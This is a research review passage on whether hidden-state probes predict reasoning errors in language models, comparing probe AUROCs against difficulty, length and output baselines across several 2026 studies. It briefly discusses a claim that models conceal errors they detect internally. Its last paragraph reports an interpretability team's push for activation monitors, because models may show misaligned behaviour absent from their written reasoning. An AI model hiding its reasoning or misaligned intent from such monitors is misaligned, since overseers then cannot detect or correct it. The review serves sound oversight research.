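Researchers can control for difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A model that samples its tokens at random may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The researchers score both answers with the probe and count how often the right one scores higher. A probe that detected only the difficulty of the question would succeed half the time, because both answers are to the same question.

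This is the strongest control available, but the two answers can still differ in length. It also excludes questions the model always gets wrong, so it cannot test whether a probe detects the self-consistent errors Tan and colleagues studied.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used this control on math problems in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the chain of thought (the steps a model writes before its answer) to predict whether the answer was wrong. They used 100 problems and estimated the probe's accuracy by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the problems and testing on the rest. Across nine models, the AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.977.

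Qwen2.5-72B had the highest score, but the researchers report no test of it on new problems. Such a test can change the result a lot. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on new problems, while Qwen2.5-3B's stayed at about 0.95.

The 72B result is also odd because this model solved only 33% of the problems, while the 3B model solved 53%. Some of the 72B model's answers may have been marked wrong because they were cut off or in a format the grader could not read, and a probe at the last token could easily detect that. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), the length limit made a large difference. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of one model's answers to school math problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers did.

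For the control, Yuan and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 50 problems. The table covers the problems that a model got right in some samples and wrong in others. The last column converts the reported effect size into an AUROC, assuming normal distributions with equal variance.

| Model | Problems with both | Average error score, right answers | Average error score, wrong answers | Approximate AUROC |
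|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Wrong answers still had higher scores, so the probe detected more than difficulty. But the 3B model's result of 0.65 is far below its result of about 0.95 across problems, which suggests that much of the higher figure came from differences between problems. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers had lower scores than correct ones, though the difference was not significant with only 14 problems.

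Yuan and colleagues also claim that models are aware of their errors from the first step but conceal them. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B's hidden state at the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier using the text of that step had 0.59. The comparison was uneven because the hidden state can also carry information about the question, whereas the classifier had only the text of the first step. Differences in question difficulty could therefore explain part of the gap without any concealment.

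### A signal that predicts errors but does not fix them

Yuan and colleagues call the signal diagnostic and not causal, because it predicted errors but did not help to correct them. They tried to use the signal to improve the answers of the 3B and 7B models in four ways:

- Steering: they subtracted the probe's direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.
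- Selection: they sampled 12 answers and chose the one with the lowest error score. The 7B model was right 70% of the time, compared with 72% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer.
- Retries: they asked the model to revise its answer. Doing this every time cost 3 points, and doing it only when the first answer was wrong gained 1 point.
- Patching: they mixed hidden states from a right answer into a new attempt. With an equal mix, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0%.

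The selection result helps separate errors from difficulty because all 12 answers are to the same problem. A probe that mainly recognised hard problems would help little in choosing among them, even if it had a high AUROC across problems. At least one of the 12 answers was right in 91% of cases, so the probe usually had a right answer to choose.

The case against a causal role is weaker. Selection and retries test whether researchers can use the score, not whether the model relies on the pattern behind it. The equal mix in the patching test disrupted the model so badly that the result reveals little about what the signal does. On problems with both right and wrong answers, subtracting the probe's direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which suggests a causal role. The gain could be chance, since the earlier control found only 13 such problems for this model.

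Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to a model's hidden states, and none consistently improved its answers. So far, researchers can predict errors from hidden states much better than they can correct them. It is still unclear whether the models themselves use the information that predicts errors.

### Predicting an error from the first 48 tokens

Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. This makes it somewhat more similar than an ordinary transformer to the Stroop network, which settles over many cycles. In a separate task of ranking finished answers, a probe at layer 8 picked one of the best answers 40% of the time after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. Information about answer quality therefore became easier to read as the model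 repeated its layers, but Kirin did not measure whether two answers competed during the loops.

The main experiments used logic questions. Each question gave facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. At first, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin then found that 56% of the answers in one set stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe might have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

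In a stricter test, the probe read only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and only in answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Kirin compared it with two baselines that did not use hidden states. One used only the probabilities of the tokens the model had written, and the other added six facts about the question, including its length and the number of rules needed to solve it.

| Questions | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC of hidden states | Gain from adding hidden states |
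|---|---|---|---|---|
| 599 of mixed difficulty | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 |
| 1,164 harder ones | Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| The same 1,164 | Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.053 |

The last gain has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be zero. A few facts about the question predicted errors as well as thousands of numbers from inside the network did. The probe may still have detected more than difficulty, because two signals can have the same AUROC and contain different information.

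On 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline with question features. This shows that the probe captured some information that the baseline did not.

Kirin then compared when the two answers in each pair first stated their conclusions. The wrong answer did so earlier in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. It seems to have mostly detected that the model was about to settle on an answer too soon. People's errors in the flanker task were similarly hasty, with wrong responses faster than right ones.

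The relationship between length and errors can therefore reverse depending on what is compared. In comparisons across different questions, long solutions are more often wrong because hard questions need more steps, but among attempts at the same question, the one that takes longer to reach a conclusion is more often right. An alarm based on length could help find hard questions and still lead to choosing the wrong answer to each of them.

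A simple classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens as text ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, so the hidden states were not necessary for the result within questions. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school math problems and 57% with another version of the model, and neither result was reliably above chance.

### Locating the step that went wrong

An error signal would be more useful if it appeared at the moment when the reasoning failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for this moment in two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used hard math problems and found the failing step as follows:

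1. Divide the model's reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens.
2. Stop the reasoning after various steps and let the model continue from there several times, usually eight.
3. Record the share of continuations from each point that reach the right answer.
4. For each point, take the highest share at that point or any later one. The failing step is the first one at which this value is 0.1 or less.

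Suppose the shares are 0.6 at the start and 0.5, 0.05, 0.3, 0 and 0 after the next five steps. The fourth step is the failing step. The second step lowered the share to 0.05, but the third raised it to 0.3, and a local mistake does not count as the failure if the model can still correct it.

The simplest baseline used only the number of steps:

predicted step = f × (number of steps − 1), rounded

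Subhnil and colleagues fitted f on other problems. Failures tended to occur late, typically about 70% of the way through the reasoning in the smaller model. With an f of 0.75, the rule would always give step 15 in a 21-step solution.

On 2,289 failures by the 4B model, the length rule came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find that step came that close 46.3% of the time, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one training setting, but no reliable gain under another. On the 8B model, a different probe scored 43% and the length rule scored 50%.

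These probes may have missed information that was present. The researchers based each label on a few continuations, so some of the steps labeled as failing were probably mislabeled. They also matched hidden states to steps incorrectly, so for about half of the solutions, the state they used for the final step came from an earlier step.

A general probe for correctness also gave no clear warning at the failing step. In the 8B model, its estimated probability that the answer would be right was only about half a percentage point lower there than at other steps equally far into the reasoning. In the 4B model, the researchers detected no difference.

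The same probe was better at judging whole solutions. It predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 and 0.77. After the researchers removed the effects of length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe's scores fell to 0.73 and 0.72, so these variables explain only part of its success.

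The probe also missed some kinds of error much more often than others. The table shows, for the 8B model, how often the probe assigned a wrong solution a probability of at least 50% of being correct.

| Kind of failure | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| The model had almost no chance of solving the problem from the start | 80% |
| The model could have succeeded until one step ruined the solution | 81% |
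| The model could still have succeeded at the last point tested | 47% |

This pattern is not good evidence of competition in the model, because it depends on how researchers train the probe. A second probe, trained with a different procedure, reversed the order of the last two kinds of failure on the same hidden states. The first probe's order fits the conflict theory, since a right answer that the model can still reach late in its reasoning may be competing with the wrong one.

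### What hidden states add to the output

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states improve error detection. Their baseline detector used the question, the answer's text, length and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers. They then added a hidden-state probe's score and measured the change in AUROC.

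Two models answered questions about computer security. In the recall task, the models had to name the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
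| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

In the recall task, a probe with an AUROC of 0.944 added almost nothing to the baseline, which was already nearly perfect. This was partly because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and the test data. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. A detector could learn which identifiers do not exist without learning anything general about errors.

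Hidden states were more useful in multiple choice, but some of the information they seemed to add was already in the model's explanation. Llama's responses usually included an explanation, but the first baseline used only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

In the multiple-choice test, the baseline included the margins and entropy over the four answer letters, which are the simplest measures of response conflict. The hidden states still improved error detection, so they contain information about errors that conflict at the output does not capture.

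### Conflict before and after two answers diverge

The probes in these four studies were trained on whether answers were right or on how likely the model was to reach a right answer. They did not measure response conflict. A probe can score high by detecting missing knowledge, haste or a hard question, so a high score is not evidence of a conflict signal. A probe's failure to find the faulty step also does not rule out competition between answers at that step.

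The comparison within questions uses attempts at the same question, which have the same hidden states until their tokens differ. Suppose the model has just written "Next, we" and gives "add" a probability of 0.55 and "subtract" 0.45. One attempt continues with "add", which is right, and the other with "subtract", which is wrong. Conflict at that point is high, but it is the same for both attempts. It can warn that the model might go wrong there, but it can't identify which attempt did.

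A conflict signal could tell the two attempts apart only if it differed after they diverged. It might differ if the correct continuation stayed active while the model wrote the wrong one, as the correct response does in the flanker simulation. Kumaran and colleagues found signals after an answer, when such a difference could appear, but their experiments did not show that the correct answer was active.

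Even if researchers found conflict in a network, they would still need to show that it predicts errors better than the question's features, the length of the reasoning and the entropy of the output. Earlier conflict could be useful even if it failed this test, since it might identify questions that need a second attempt or an outside check.

### Using a probe to decide which answers to trust

A signal that partly reflects difficulty can still help someone decide which answers to check. A system can also use the signal for abstention, which means withholding the answers that seem least reliable. The share of answers it still gives is called coverage.

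Kirin tested this on 614 answers to the logic questions. At 70% coverage, 92.6% of the accepted answers were right when the ranking used hidden states as well as surface features such as length and token probabilities, compared with 88.4% when it used surface features alone. Among about 430 accepted answers, that difference would reduce the errors from roughly 50 to 32.

The probe in this test used the reasoning up to the final-answer line, and many solutions already contained their conclusion by that point, so it was mostly useful for checking finished work. The surface features also did not include question difficulty, which might account for some of the gain.

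Agreement among repeated answers is a strong alternative because a model's consistent answers are usually right. Kirin generated four answers to each question and built a baseline from their agreement, length and token probabilities, and from the question's features. Adding the probe that read only the first 48 tokens made no measurable difference to abstention. The probe's advantage is that it gives a score before the model has finished one answer.

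The early probe captured some information that agreement lacked. Among 1,855 answers that matched all the other readable answers to the same question, 36 were wrong, and the probe separated these from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.69. But errors are so rare in this group that most alarms would be false. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of the right answers would catch about 10 of the 36 errors and raise about 180 false alarms.

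A probe also has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers worked almost equally well on closely related versions of the model. But when Kirin used them to identify which of the model's own answers were right, their AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48. That test covered just 16 questions, so it is weak evidence of how badly the probes transfer, but it gives no reason to expect them to work.

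In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that middle layers consistently carried the most informative signal of hallucination, but that the best layer varied considerably between datasets and models. They developed a way to choose a good layer without labelled examples, based on how many independent directions the hidden states vary in, though they still needed labelled answers to train the probe. They also got better results from the hidden state at the end of the first sentence than at the end of the whole response, where repetition and changes of topic can obscure the signal.

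In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the output and the written reasoning may catch fewer problems. The team's monitoring work focuses on misaligned behaviour that models do not mention in their written reasoning, rather than wrong answers.
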